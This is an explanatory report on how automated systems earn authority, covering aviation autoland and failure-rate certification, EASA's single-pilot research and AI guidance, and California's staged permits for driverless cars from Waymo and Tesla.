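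For Category I, the aircraft needs little more than a receiver for the beams. Category II adds a radio altimeter, duplicate receivers and warnings if the aircraft strays from the beam. For Category III, the manufacturer must also show that the autopilot lands accurately in the full range of expected winds, runway slopes and aircraft weights. European certification rules, for example, allow no more than one landing in a million to touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway. No manufacturer can fly millions of test landings, so engineers simulate them and fly far fewer real ones to check that the simulation is accurate.

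The airport has to meet its own standard, with more accurate and reliable beams, more lights along the runway, and backup power that takes over within about a second. In low visibility, controllers also keep vehicles and other aircraft away from the transmitters and leave larger gaps between arrivals, because a large metal object can bend a beam. In November 2011, the crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 made an automatic landing at Munich in weather that did not require controllers to protect the beams. A departing aircraft disturbed the centreline signal, and the 777 ran off the runway onto the grass. Nobody was hurt, and the autopilot had correctly followed a bad signal. The operating domain for automatic landing therefore includes what other aircraft at the airport are doing.

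Pilots train for each category in a simulator, where instructors make equipment fail at the worst moments, and they must practise regularly to stay qualified. For many years, European rules also required airlines to earn approval gradually. An airline had to complete at least 30 approaches and landings on each type of aircraft, or 100 if it wanted a decision height below 50 feet. A newcomer needed six months of Category I operations on the type before it could begin Category II or IIIA, and another six months before Category IIIB. An airline could not skip these stages even if its aircraft had a fully certified autopilot, because the regulator was also judging its maintenance, training and procedures.

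### What happens when the autopilot fails

The hardest step was removing the pilot's ability to rescue a failed landing. A fail-passive autopilot switches itself off after a fault without pushing the aircraft off its path. It might have two computers that compare their results and disconnect if the results differ, since the comparison can't show which one is wrong. The pilot must then land by hand or climb away. This is acceptable if the pilots can see some of the runway by the decision height, so airlines use such systems mostly in the milder part of Category III.

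A fail-operational autopilot can complete the landing after a fault. The Trident had three channels, so two could outvote a faulty third. Other aircraft use two pairs of computers. The computers in each pair check each other, and the second pair takes over if the first fails. Regulators require a fail-operational system when the crew is allowed to land without seeing the runway.

Crews using a fail-operational system also work with an alert height, typically 100 or 200 feet. If a channel fails above it, they break off the approach or switch to a higher minimum. If one fails below it, they let the autopilot continue. The aircraft is then less than 20 seconds from the ground at a normal rate of descent, so a second, unrelated failure in that time is very unlikely. During those seconds the autopilot is its own fallback, which is close to what the driving scale requires at Level 4. The pilots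 get control back once the aircraft has slowed on the runway.

### One failure in a billion hours

Certification engineers use a general method to decide how reliable such a system must be. They list the ways each function can fail, judge how bad the result of each failure would be, and set a maximum probability for that failure.

| Severity | Typical result | Maximum probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
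|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

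Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from accident records and an assumption. Airliners of the period had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore wanted all system failures together to cause no more than one serious accident in ten million hours. They assumed, without counting, that an airliner had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours. The rule also forbids any single fault from causing a catastrophe, however improbable the fault, which protects against errors in the calculation.

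An airline could not observe such a rate in service, so engineers calculate it from the known failure rates of parts. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Multiplying the rates is valid only if nothing can disable both channels at once, so certification engineers spend much of their effort looking for power supplies, sensors and mistakes that the channels share.

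Software does not fit this method, because it doesn't wear out. A program with a mistake will fail every time the triggering conditions occur, and two copies will fail together. Regulators therefore assign software a design assurance level, from A to E, instead of asking for a failure rate. The level depends on the worst result of the software's failure and determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it. The industry standard DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, sets 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E.

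At the higher levels, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and every piece of code back to a requirement. Level C requires tests that run every statement, and Level B adds tests that take every branch. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program lowers the nose only when the aircraft is too slow and the flaps are up, testers must show that changing either condition alone stops it from doing so. Someone other than the developer must carry out many of these checks.

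The numerical limits in this standard apply to failures of a whole function. For the software inside it, regulators rely on evidence of careful work, and no one has shown by testing that a Level A program fails less than once in a billion hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI, therefore reads too much into the standard when it treats it as proof that numerical safety thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. The very good record of airliner software is a reason to trust this development process, but the process depends on requirements that people can write down and code that they can trace. It also depends on someone correctly judging at the start how severe a failure would be, which Boeing failed to do when it assessed the flight-control software behind two 737 MAX crashes.

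Doctors who decide whether pilots are fit to fly have used similar arithmetic for people. Their 1% rule allows an airline pilot up to a 1% chance per year of suddenly becoming unable to fly, or about one in a million per hour. A collapse would be immediately dangerous during only about a tenth of a typical flight, and simulator trials suggested that the other pilot would then fail to recover the aircraft about once in a hundred cases. Multiplying the three gives a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of losing the aircraft this way. The second pilot is a redundant channel that reduces the risk by a factor of a hundred, and an aircraft with one pilot would need another safeguard that reduces it as much.

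### When the machine outranks a person

Aviation already gives machines priority over people in a few emergencies. The most common case is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It exchanges radio signals with equipment on nearby aircraft and calculates whether any of them is about to come too close. It first warns the pilots, then issues an instruction, called a resolution advisory, to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

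For years the rules did not say clearly enough what a pilot should do if a controller's instruction contradicted the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller at the Zurich control centre was handling all the traffic while his colleague rested, and technicians had taken some of his radar functions and telephone lines out of service for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later the Tupolev's TCAS signalled a climb, while the Boeing's signalled a descent. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

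German investigators found the international rules and the operators' manuals incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

TCAS takes priority over the controller because the units on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions. Telling one crew to climb is safe only if the other is not climbing too. The controller cannot see this coordination in time, so even a sensible instruction from the ground can undo it. Engineers later improved the system's ability to reverse its instructions when one crew does not comply. TCAS has this priority only over vertical movement and for less than a minute. Pilots normally still move the controls, though Airbus has since offered autopilots that fly the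 manoeuvre.

Some fighter jets go further and can take control from the pilot to avoid a crash. The US Air Force began installing an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16s in 2014, after decades in which pilots had flown working aircraft into the ground. Some had lost consciousness in hard turns, and others were disoriented or concentrating on a target. The system continually compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

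The system's designers made doing no harm their first requirement, not getting in the pilot's way their second, and preventing collisions their third. It therefore waits until a conscious pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already. If it intervened sooner, pilots who fly low on purpose would switch it off and lose its protection. The pilot can also override it.

By 2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, and the number of pilots has since passed ten. One was a student who passed out during a turn over Arizona, and his jet fell into a supersonic dive before the system recovered it. Counting saves requires judging what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. The count doesn't include unnecessary interventions, which the designers worked hard to prevent.

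### The first emergency autoland

Small aircraft often have only one pilot, and if that pilot collapses, the passengers may have no way to land. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, built Autoland for this situation. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It chooses an airport, steers around terrain and bad weather, announces by radio what it will do, lands, and stops the aircraft on the runway. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified it in 2020.

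Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. King Air Magazine reports that a workshop had added the system to the 1984 aircraft only that February. According to Flying's *Garmin Autoland passes first real world test*, the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet and the system switched itself on. It landed the aircraft safely. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control, which could easily be taken to mean that nobody on board was fit to fly.

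Both pilots were conscious. They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. *Flying* attributes their choice to the complex conditions they faced. Autoland's first real emergency therefore tested its ability to fly and land, but not its original purpose of rescuing passengers when no pilot can fly. It also showed that capable but overloaded pilots can hand the flying to a machine and monitor it, a use that gets less attention.

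Autoland was approved as a last resort, not as a replacement for an airliner's second pilot. If a lone pilot collapses, the likely alternative is a crash, so a system that works most of the time saves many lives. An airline that removes a pilot from every flight has to show that the machine is as good as a second healthy pilot, who almost never fails at the same time as the first, and one successful landing is very little evidence of that.

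### One pilot awake and one asleep

Aircraft manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider two ways of flying airliners with fewer people at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, and both would be present for take-off and landing. Long flights that now carry three or four pilots could then carry two. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would be alone in the cockpit for the whole flight.

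EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study the first idea. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives their conclusions. The researchers asked whether flying with one pilot asleep would be as safe as flying with two awake. They first modelled how an ordinary crew handles about two dozen situations, from talking to controllers to an engine failure, and examined what would change in each if one pilot were absent. They also reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots across Europe and ran two experiments in realistic simulators. They used an Airbus A320 simulator to study tiredness, boredom and waking up, and an A350 simulator to study normal flight and equipment failures. Solo periods lasted up to 150 minutes.

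When nothing went wrong, the pilots rated their workload while flying alone as comfortable, but they were bored, and 80% of the crews reported high levels of fatigue. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In a scenario with a sick passenger, one pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and discovered the mistake only when the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together.

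This kind of cross-checking was one of three things for which the researchers found no adequate replacement. A computer can make some predictable checks, such as whether a pilot has entered a possible altitude, but it cannot yet check every judgement a crew may have to make. Pilots who check their own decisions may repeat their mistakes.

Another problem was noticing when a pilot is no longer fit to fly. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice when a colleague feigned subtle incapacitation. A good colleague may notice sweating, a change in skin colour or an odd remark, and can ask a question. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacity. Cameras that track the eyelids may work poorly in dim light or when a pilot wears sunglasses, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies. Cabin crew could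 look in every 15 minutes, but they might come too late, and cargo aircraft have none.

Waking the second pilot also takes time. Earlier research suggests that people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. Most participants found it hard to follow a fixed recovery period in the simulator, and captains in particular thought it unrealistic to stand by during an emergency on their own aircraft. Some emergencies allow no recovery period at all. If a cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask within that time. Certification engineers look for shared causes like this, in which one event threatens both pilots at once.

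Toilet breaks were another obstacle. Pilots usually take one about every two hours, but the longest solo period exceeds that, and a pilot who is alone must stay strapped in.

Some results were better for the manufacturers. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, and the experiment found no effect of recent sleep on performance. This is weak evidence of safety, though, because the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part. Pilots who called their colleague back early had less work later, which suggests that a good procedure could help.

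The researchers concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They reached this conclusion because aviation usually puts the burden of proof on the people who want a change. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so for many situations the researchers could only list what such systems would need to do. They did not find that flying with one pilot asleep causes more accidents, and their experiment had only a handful of crews, too few to show whether it does.

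### The manufacturers and the unions

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. They can point to European rules that already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly, while the other flies. The proposal would make such breaks much longer and routine, and the resting pilot would usually sleep outside the cockpit.

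Their better reply is that the study examined a cockpit they do not intend to use. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA limited the finding on one-pilot crews to current cockpit designs. EASA had already said that January that cockpits would need to change. By then Airbus had tested an automated emergency diversion on an A350, in which the aircraft selects an airport and flies there if the crew cannot. This would help if a pilot were incapacitated, but less if a fit pilot made a bad decision, because nothing would trigger the automation to take over.

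Pilots' unions have opposed both ideas from the beginning. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, accepted that the study was "not a final verdict" but warned against compromising safety for commercial convenience, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The European Cockpit Association has campaigned under the slogan "One Means None", because a flight with one pilot at the controls has none if that pilot collapses. Pilots have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so neither is neutral, but the simulator results support the unions' argument about cross-checking.

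The study gives technical reasons for EASA's pause that would remain even if every union dropped its objection. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) presents the pause as a response to union opposition, which may have influenced the timing. The study also weakens the commercial case, because the researchers found no clear savings to offset the cost of new equipment and training without a change to the limits on pilots' working hours, which they did not expect.

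The study and the unions both rely on a second person who is awake and follows the flight closely enough to notice a mistake. Having two pilots does not guarantee this. When the autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, the two pilots at the controls failed to recover a flyable aircraft. Deciding whether a machine could replace the second pilot requires knowing how often one person and a machine would fail, compared with how often two people fail together. Nobody yet has good data on how a person and a machine would do.

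### Software that learns

Conventional autopilots follow rules that engineers wrote, so the engineers can trace the code back to its requirements. A neural network gets its behaviour from training examples. It may contain millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement, so running every line of its code reveals little about what it will do. EASA has spent several years working out how to certify such software.

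The agency first divided AI applications into three levels by how people and the system share decisions. It has since added a Level 0 for background analysis with no direct link to a decision.

| EASA level | Division of authority |
|---|---|
| 1, assistance | The system helps a person to perceive (1A) or to choose (1B). The person decides and acts. |
| 2, human-AI teaming | The system may choose and carry out actions. A person oversees all of them and can override any of them. In 2A it helps with the person's task, and in 2B they share a goal. |
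| 3, advanced automation | The system has full authority. A person monitors it remotely (3A) or is not involved (3B). |

These levels describe how much authority an application has, not how dangerous its failure would be. EASA notes in its 2024 guidance that even a Level 1A application could be critical to safety, for example if a pilot depended on what it displayed. It therefore also grades each application by the harm its failure could do, using the same design assurance levels as for other software. Using separate scales avoids a weakness of the driving levels, which combine several questions in one number.

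The strictest limits come from the second scale. Under the 2024 guidance, EASA would not at first accept machine learning in any component that needs assurance level A or B, the levels for functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. It limited unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data, to level D. Designers can sometimes lower the level of a conventional component if an independent backup protects against its failure. EASA ruled this out for machine-learning components until people have more experience with them.

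As a result, a conventional program is allowed to land an airliner in fog when nobody can see the runway, but a neural network with the same authority is not, because there is no accepted way to check the network. EASA acknowledged that methods for meeting some of the most demanding objectives did not yet exist.

It proposes replacing code tracing with "learning assurance". Developers define the operating domain in detail, show that the training data covers it correctly and completely, and test whether the model performs well on data not used in training. They must also provide a way to detect when the aircraft is outside the conditions the model was trained for. Much of the assurance therefore depends on the data rather than the code. The approach works best for a narrow task such as recognising a runway, where engineers can list the relevant conditions, including lighting, weather and camera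 angle.

EASA began turning the guidance into rules in November 2025 with a formal proposal that also implements the European Union's AI Act for aviation. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website about drone rules, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 but excludes systems that could fail catastrophically and systems that continue to learn in service. If that summary is complete, the proposal may allow AI in some hazardous functions that the 2024 guidance had ruled out.

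In June 2026 the agency released a draft third version of its guidance. EASA (2026) describes it as the first version to explore Level 3, including operations with no human present, and to cover reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports two other changes. If developers can show that an AI system makes flying safer overall, EASA might lower the system's required assurance level by one step, except for the most catastrophic failures. Developers could also gather evidence in "shadow operations", which resemble the shadow mode that operators used with rovers and rockets.

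The first of these changes would alter a principle of certification. Regulators have traditionally judged a system by what happens when it fails, giving it no credit for the accidents it prevents. That can keep a useful but imperfect system out of the cockpit, and emergency autoland shows why the benefit matters. The danger is that the lower standard would apply from the first day, when developers would usually have to estimate the benefit from little flight experience.

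The draft also lets developers use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in low-criticality functions. EASA thinks no one can currently certify artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could take on any task. Comments on the draft closed in August. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each field of aviation.

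The FAA has moved in the same direction with less detailed rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use, and favours starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Staff would mostly supervise these highly automated aircraft instead of steering them. The drones would carry no passengers, and the proposal would not change the two-pilot rule for airlines.

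In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It advised them to ask whether the person could realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong.

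## What must a driverless car pass before each step?

Driverless cars rely on neural networks to recognise their surroundings and often to choose what to do next. Engineers cannot check this software the way they check an autopilot's, so California makes companies collect evidence on public roads. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then runs them driverless, with no human in the car responsible for taking over. It may put the cars into general use only after completing both steps. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit for each step, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

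California's DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must now complete the stages in order, drive a minimum distance at each, and prepare a safety case. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Permission for a driverless car | Driver's seat | Main requirements | Fares |
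|---|---|---|---|
| DMV testing permit, with driver | Trained test driver | Trials under controlled conditions, $5 million of insurance, safety case | No |
| DMV driverless testing permit | Empty | 50,000 miles with a test driver, safety case, plans for remote support and emergencies | No |
| DMV deployment permit | Empty | 50,000 more miles without a driver, safety case, certification to federal standards | Only with CPUC approval |
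| CPUC driverless deployment | Empty | DMV deployment permit, insurance, passenger safety plan | Yes |

Heavy trucks, which California did not allow to drive themselves before these rules, need ten times the mileage. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, puts the total at a million miles, at least 200,000 of them in California.

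### From test driver to empty seat

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the conditions for the first two permits. Before a car goes on a public road, the company must test it in controlled conditions that match its intended operating domain as closely as practicable. Test drivers must have held a valid licence for three years and have had no recent at-fault crash that injured someone. Their training must take into account the technology's maturity, since supervising an early prototype differs from supervising a car that rarely errs.

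The company must report every time a test driver took over because the system had failed, even if a simulation suggests that the car would have avoided a crash by itself. Otherwise the company, which builds the simulation, could use it to explain away its most serious failures.

Before removing the driver, the company must have driven 50,000 miles in autonomous mode throughout the operating domain and must hand over the past year's records of system failures, collisions and hard braking. Many of the other conditions cover what a test driver did besides driving, such as talking to police or moving the car out of a fire engine's way. Remote staff must answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and the company must direct its cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. The car must be able to reach a safe stop if its systems fail, and the company must explain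 what happens if the communication link fails too.

The next 50,000 miles, with nobody at the wheel, provide evidence of how the car copes with problems on its own. Supervised driving cannot provide this because a test driver may take over before a small problem becomes serious. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the application for general use to list every time a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it away. The company must also certify that the car cannot drive itself outside its approved operating domain.

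Fifty thousand miles is about as far as four average American drivers travel in a year. Driving that far can expose a fault that recurs every few hundred miles, but it shows almost nothing about how often the car would kill someone. The mileage requirement is therefore a minimum that keeps out unprepared companies, and most of the argument that the car is safe has to come from the safety case. Its 14 required elements include testing, cybersecurity, maintenance and misuse by passengers, and the DMV may ask outside experts to review it. Unlike aviation regulators, the DMV sets no maximum probability of a fatal failure and instead asks whether the risk is unreasonable, which leaves much more to judgement.

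A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it changes the level of automation, type of road, geographic area, hours of operation or vehicle model, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, or removes a restriction such as one on driving in bad weather. Each change requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles.

New driving software is not one of the seven. A company can replace the program that drives its cars without collecting new miles for the state, as long as the cars stay within the permit's limits and have no undisclosed functions. The omission is reasonable because requiring 25,000 miles for each release would delay safety fixes. But it leaves the company to decide whether each new version is ready, while the state judges only the company and its operating domain.

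### Permission to charge fares

The CPUC leaves driving safety to the DMV and focuses on protecting passengers. According to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), a company's passenger safety plan must explain how people will find the right car, reach staff during a ride and get help if someone hostile approaches, and how all this will work for passengers with disabilities.

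Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, took four years to get through the commission's stages. In July 2019 it received permission to carry passengers with a safety operator behind the wheel (Crowe, 2019). It could not charge them until February 2022, when the commission announced permits for paid rides with a safety driver (CPUC, 2022). The commission approved Waymo's driverless pilot, again without fares, in November 2022 (CPUC, *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*). Paid driverless rides in San Francisco followed in August 2023.

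Each expansion since then has needed approval from both agencies. The DMV approved a much larger area in November 2025, but the CPUC did not agree until August 2026, after asking Waymo how it would keep unaccompanied children out of its cars and protect riders during major disruptions. The decision added Sacramento and San Diego, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*.

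San Diego's public transport agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. CPUC staff rejected the protest because they could consider only whether Waymo's plan met existing requirements. They referred road safety questions to the DMV and policy questions to a separate proceeding. The company gives local authorities written notice before it begins, but they have no veto. Although this keeps rules from varying between cities, it leaves the people who know a city's trolley crossings best with little formal say in whether the cars are ready for them.

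### How Waymo adds roads and cities

Waymo's testing sequence has more steps than the state's. Its engineers begin with simulation, where they can replay situations its cars have met and vary the speed or position of everyone involved. They then stage awkward encounters on closed courses, including one on a former air force base in California's Central Valley. Next, the cars drive on public roads with trained specialists at the wheel. When a specialist takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise. This gives them some of the benefit of shadow mode, although the simulated road users may not react as real ones would.

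Employees are usually the first to ride without a specialist, followed by invited members of the public and then by anyone with the app. The stages have sometimes lasted years. Waymo began testing without anyone at the wheel in a suburb of Phoenix in 2017 and opened driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020. Its employees began taking driverless freeway trips around Phoenix in January 2024, and the public followed in November 2025.

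The company left freeways until late because they require a different safe fallback. On a city street, a car that can't handle a situation can often stop at the kerb with little danger. Stopping in a freeway lane may cause a crash, so the car has to keep driving well enough to reach a shoulder or an exit.

Waymo has expanded to new cities faster. It operates in 15, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Much of the evidence from Phoenix or San Francisco carries over, because the car has already learned to handle cyclists, junctions and double-parked vans. Specialists still drive in each new city to map it and find local differences, such as snow or habits at junctions.

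Even this cautious sequence missed a problem on freeways. In November 2026, a year after the public rides began, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that the company had suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them. Road crews set up and move closures from night to night, so a car can drive many miles on one freeway and encounter few of them. An operating domain defined by road type includes these closures whether or not the company has thoroughly tested its cars in them.

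### Deciding that a software release is ready

Because the state does not approve each software release, Waymo's internal review is the main check on new versions. The company measures each candidate release against a set of criteria. Engineers estimate how often cars running it would crash and how badly people would be hurt. They also check whether the cars obey traffic law, resist hacking and avoid getting stuck. Senior staff then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

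One test puts the software into simulated conflicts, such as another car running a red light, and compares it with a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the hazard. This standard is demanding because many real crashes involve drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The test depends on engineers choosing the right conflicts to simulate. They also have to look at individual situations, not just the average, because retraining a neural network can improve its driving overall but make it worse at something it used to do well.

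Waymo knows far more about its software than any regulator, and it can hold back a bad release within hours. It also loses money when it delays a good one. Waymo has published its criteria, so outsiders can judge the method. They still cannot see most of the results for a particular release, so the public crash record remains the best outside check.

### What remote staff may do

California distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, or tells it to stop safely, but does not drive it. Remote drivers need a DMV permit and a clean driving record. Assistants need a valid driving licence and training for each kind of request they handle. The DMV text does not specify which country must have issued the licence, and Waymo told the US Senate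 in February 2026 that some of its assistants work in the Philippines.

Waymo's staff mainly assist the cars. If a car cannot tell which lane is open at a roadworks, it can send them pictures and a question. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car decides whether it can follow the advice safely. The car must remain safe while it waits, so a communication delay should leave it stationary rather than out of control. The car decides when to request help, and nobody approves each manoeuvre or watches each car, so the arrangement is neither human in the loop nor human on the loop in the usual sense.

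The arrangement works while few cars need help at once. During the power cut in San Francisco, traffic lights failed across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but some first sent staff a request for confirmation. The power cut caused requests to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood still at junctions.

The DMV now requires companies to explain how they set the number of assistants they have available. California's legislature has gone further with a new law, SB 1246. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law requires stronger operator support from 2028 and allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

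### Tesla's route

Tesla took the opposite approach, selling a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to ordinary customers. They may use it on almost any road but must watch and be ready to take over at once. Tesla classes the system as Level 2, and California requires permits only from Level 3 upwards, so the company has been able to release it throughout the state without test mileage or a safety case. For several years up to 2025, Tesla reported no autonomous test miles to the DMV, although customers were using the system every day.

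The DMV's rules let it question such labels. To decide whether a car belongs at Level 3 or above, it may use demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage. The rules also prohibit companies from advertising a car as autonomous unless it meets the legal definition.

Tesla then removes the supervisor in chosen places. In June 2025 it began a robotaxi service in part of Austin, Texas, with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides there with no employee in the car. When the service began, Texas required nothing like California's sequence of permits. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla launched its ride service with a human driver behind the wheel, so it did not need a driverless permit. To remove that driver under the 2026 rules, Tesla would have to start with the same supervised test miles as any other company. Miles driven by its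 customers would not count, because employees or other authorised test drivers must drive the test miles under a testing permit.

The CPUC is considering how to treat such services. CPUC (2025) opened a rulemaking that covers driver-assistance systems and personally owned autonomous cars, and Tesla (2026) filed comments on it in February.

The case for Tesla's route rests on scale. Its customers buy their own cars and have driven billions of miles with the system, far more than any company could pay test drivers to cover. A fleet that size encounters rare events sooner and in more kinds of places. If the software learns to drive almost anywhere, Tesla could open new cities quickly without Waymo's expensive sensors and detailed maps.

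But those miles measure how well the car and an attentive driver perform together. Customers take over when they feel uneasy and may not use the system in conditions they distrust, so the record leaves out much of the driving that a driverless car would have to do. The public also bears the risk of early versions supervised by untrained customers. Waymo collects fewer miles, but many of them come from cars driving in a defined area with nobody in the driver's seat, which is the kind of service it wants to expand. Waymo's miles are therefore better evidence for deciding whether to remove the driver.

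The two routes have become more similar. When Tesla removes the supervisor, it also limits the service to an area it has prepared, starts with few cars and expands as it gains experience. Its billions of supervised miles may have improved the software, but Tesla has still needed a separate stage to test whether the car can drive without supervision.

### Approval before sale, or recall afterwards

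California's permits are unusual in the United States, where federal law lets manufacturers sell cars after certifying for themselves that the cars meet federal safety standards. *Section 228.00* of the California Code of Regulations traces this system to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which gave the federal government the power to set those standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test cars already on sale, investigate defects and require a recall.

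The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but do not test how well an automated system drives. They and other vehicle rules assume a human driver. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, built a vehicle without a speedometer, rear-view mirrors or windscreen wipers, and had to ask the CPUC for an exemption from inspection rules that list such parts. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposal from one of the commissioners, would make that exemption unnecessary for equipment the law does not require.

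Europe, Japan and many other countries use rules agreed at the United Nations, under which a government authority must approve a type of vehicle or system before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first binding international rule for Level 3 driving. It covered automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, but each manufacturer still has to prove its own system at the higher speed. Mercedes-Benz won approval for its system at 60 km/h in 2021, and in 2024 Germany approved it for only 95 km/h.

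| | UN Regulation 157 | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | An authority audits the manufacturer's safety processes and checks the system on a track and on the road | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets equipment standards |
| New software | The manufacturer must seek further approval if an update affects what the authority approved | No approval needed |
| After launch | The manufacturer monitors the system and reports safety problems, and the authority can withdraw approval | The manufacturer reports certain crashes, and the regulator can investigate and require a recall |

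UN and California rules differ significantly in how they treat new software. The UN rules require a manufacturer to track which updates affect an approved function, which closes much of the gap that California leaves open. But the UN approach delays releases: Tesla gave American customers its supervised system without asking any regulator first, while in Europe it had to seek approval from the Dutch vehicle authority.

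Prior approval can stop a dangerous design before it reaches the road, but regulators can only test for dangers they have thought of. Regulation 157 could be precise because lane keeping on a motorway is a narrow task. Self-certification lets useful technology arrive sooner and relies on the threat of recalls and lawsuits to keep companies careful, but the first sign of a serious fault may be an injury. California's approach reduces that risk, at some commercial cost. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the state had lost considerable ground in autonomous trucking to Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for testing and deployment.

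The newer UN rules cover automated driving in general, including cars with no driver. A UN working party completed the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. Since nobody can write a test for every situation such a car will encounter, the draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests on tracks and real roads, and continued monitoring after launch. The negotiators prepared one version for countries that approve vehicles before sale and another for countries where manufacturers certify their own, so the United States could adopt the same technical requirements and keep self-certification.

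## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

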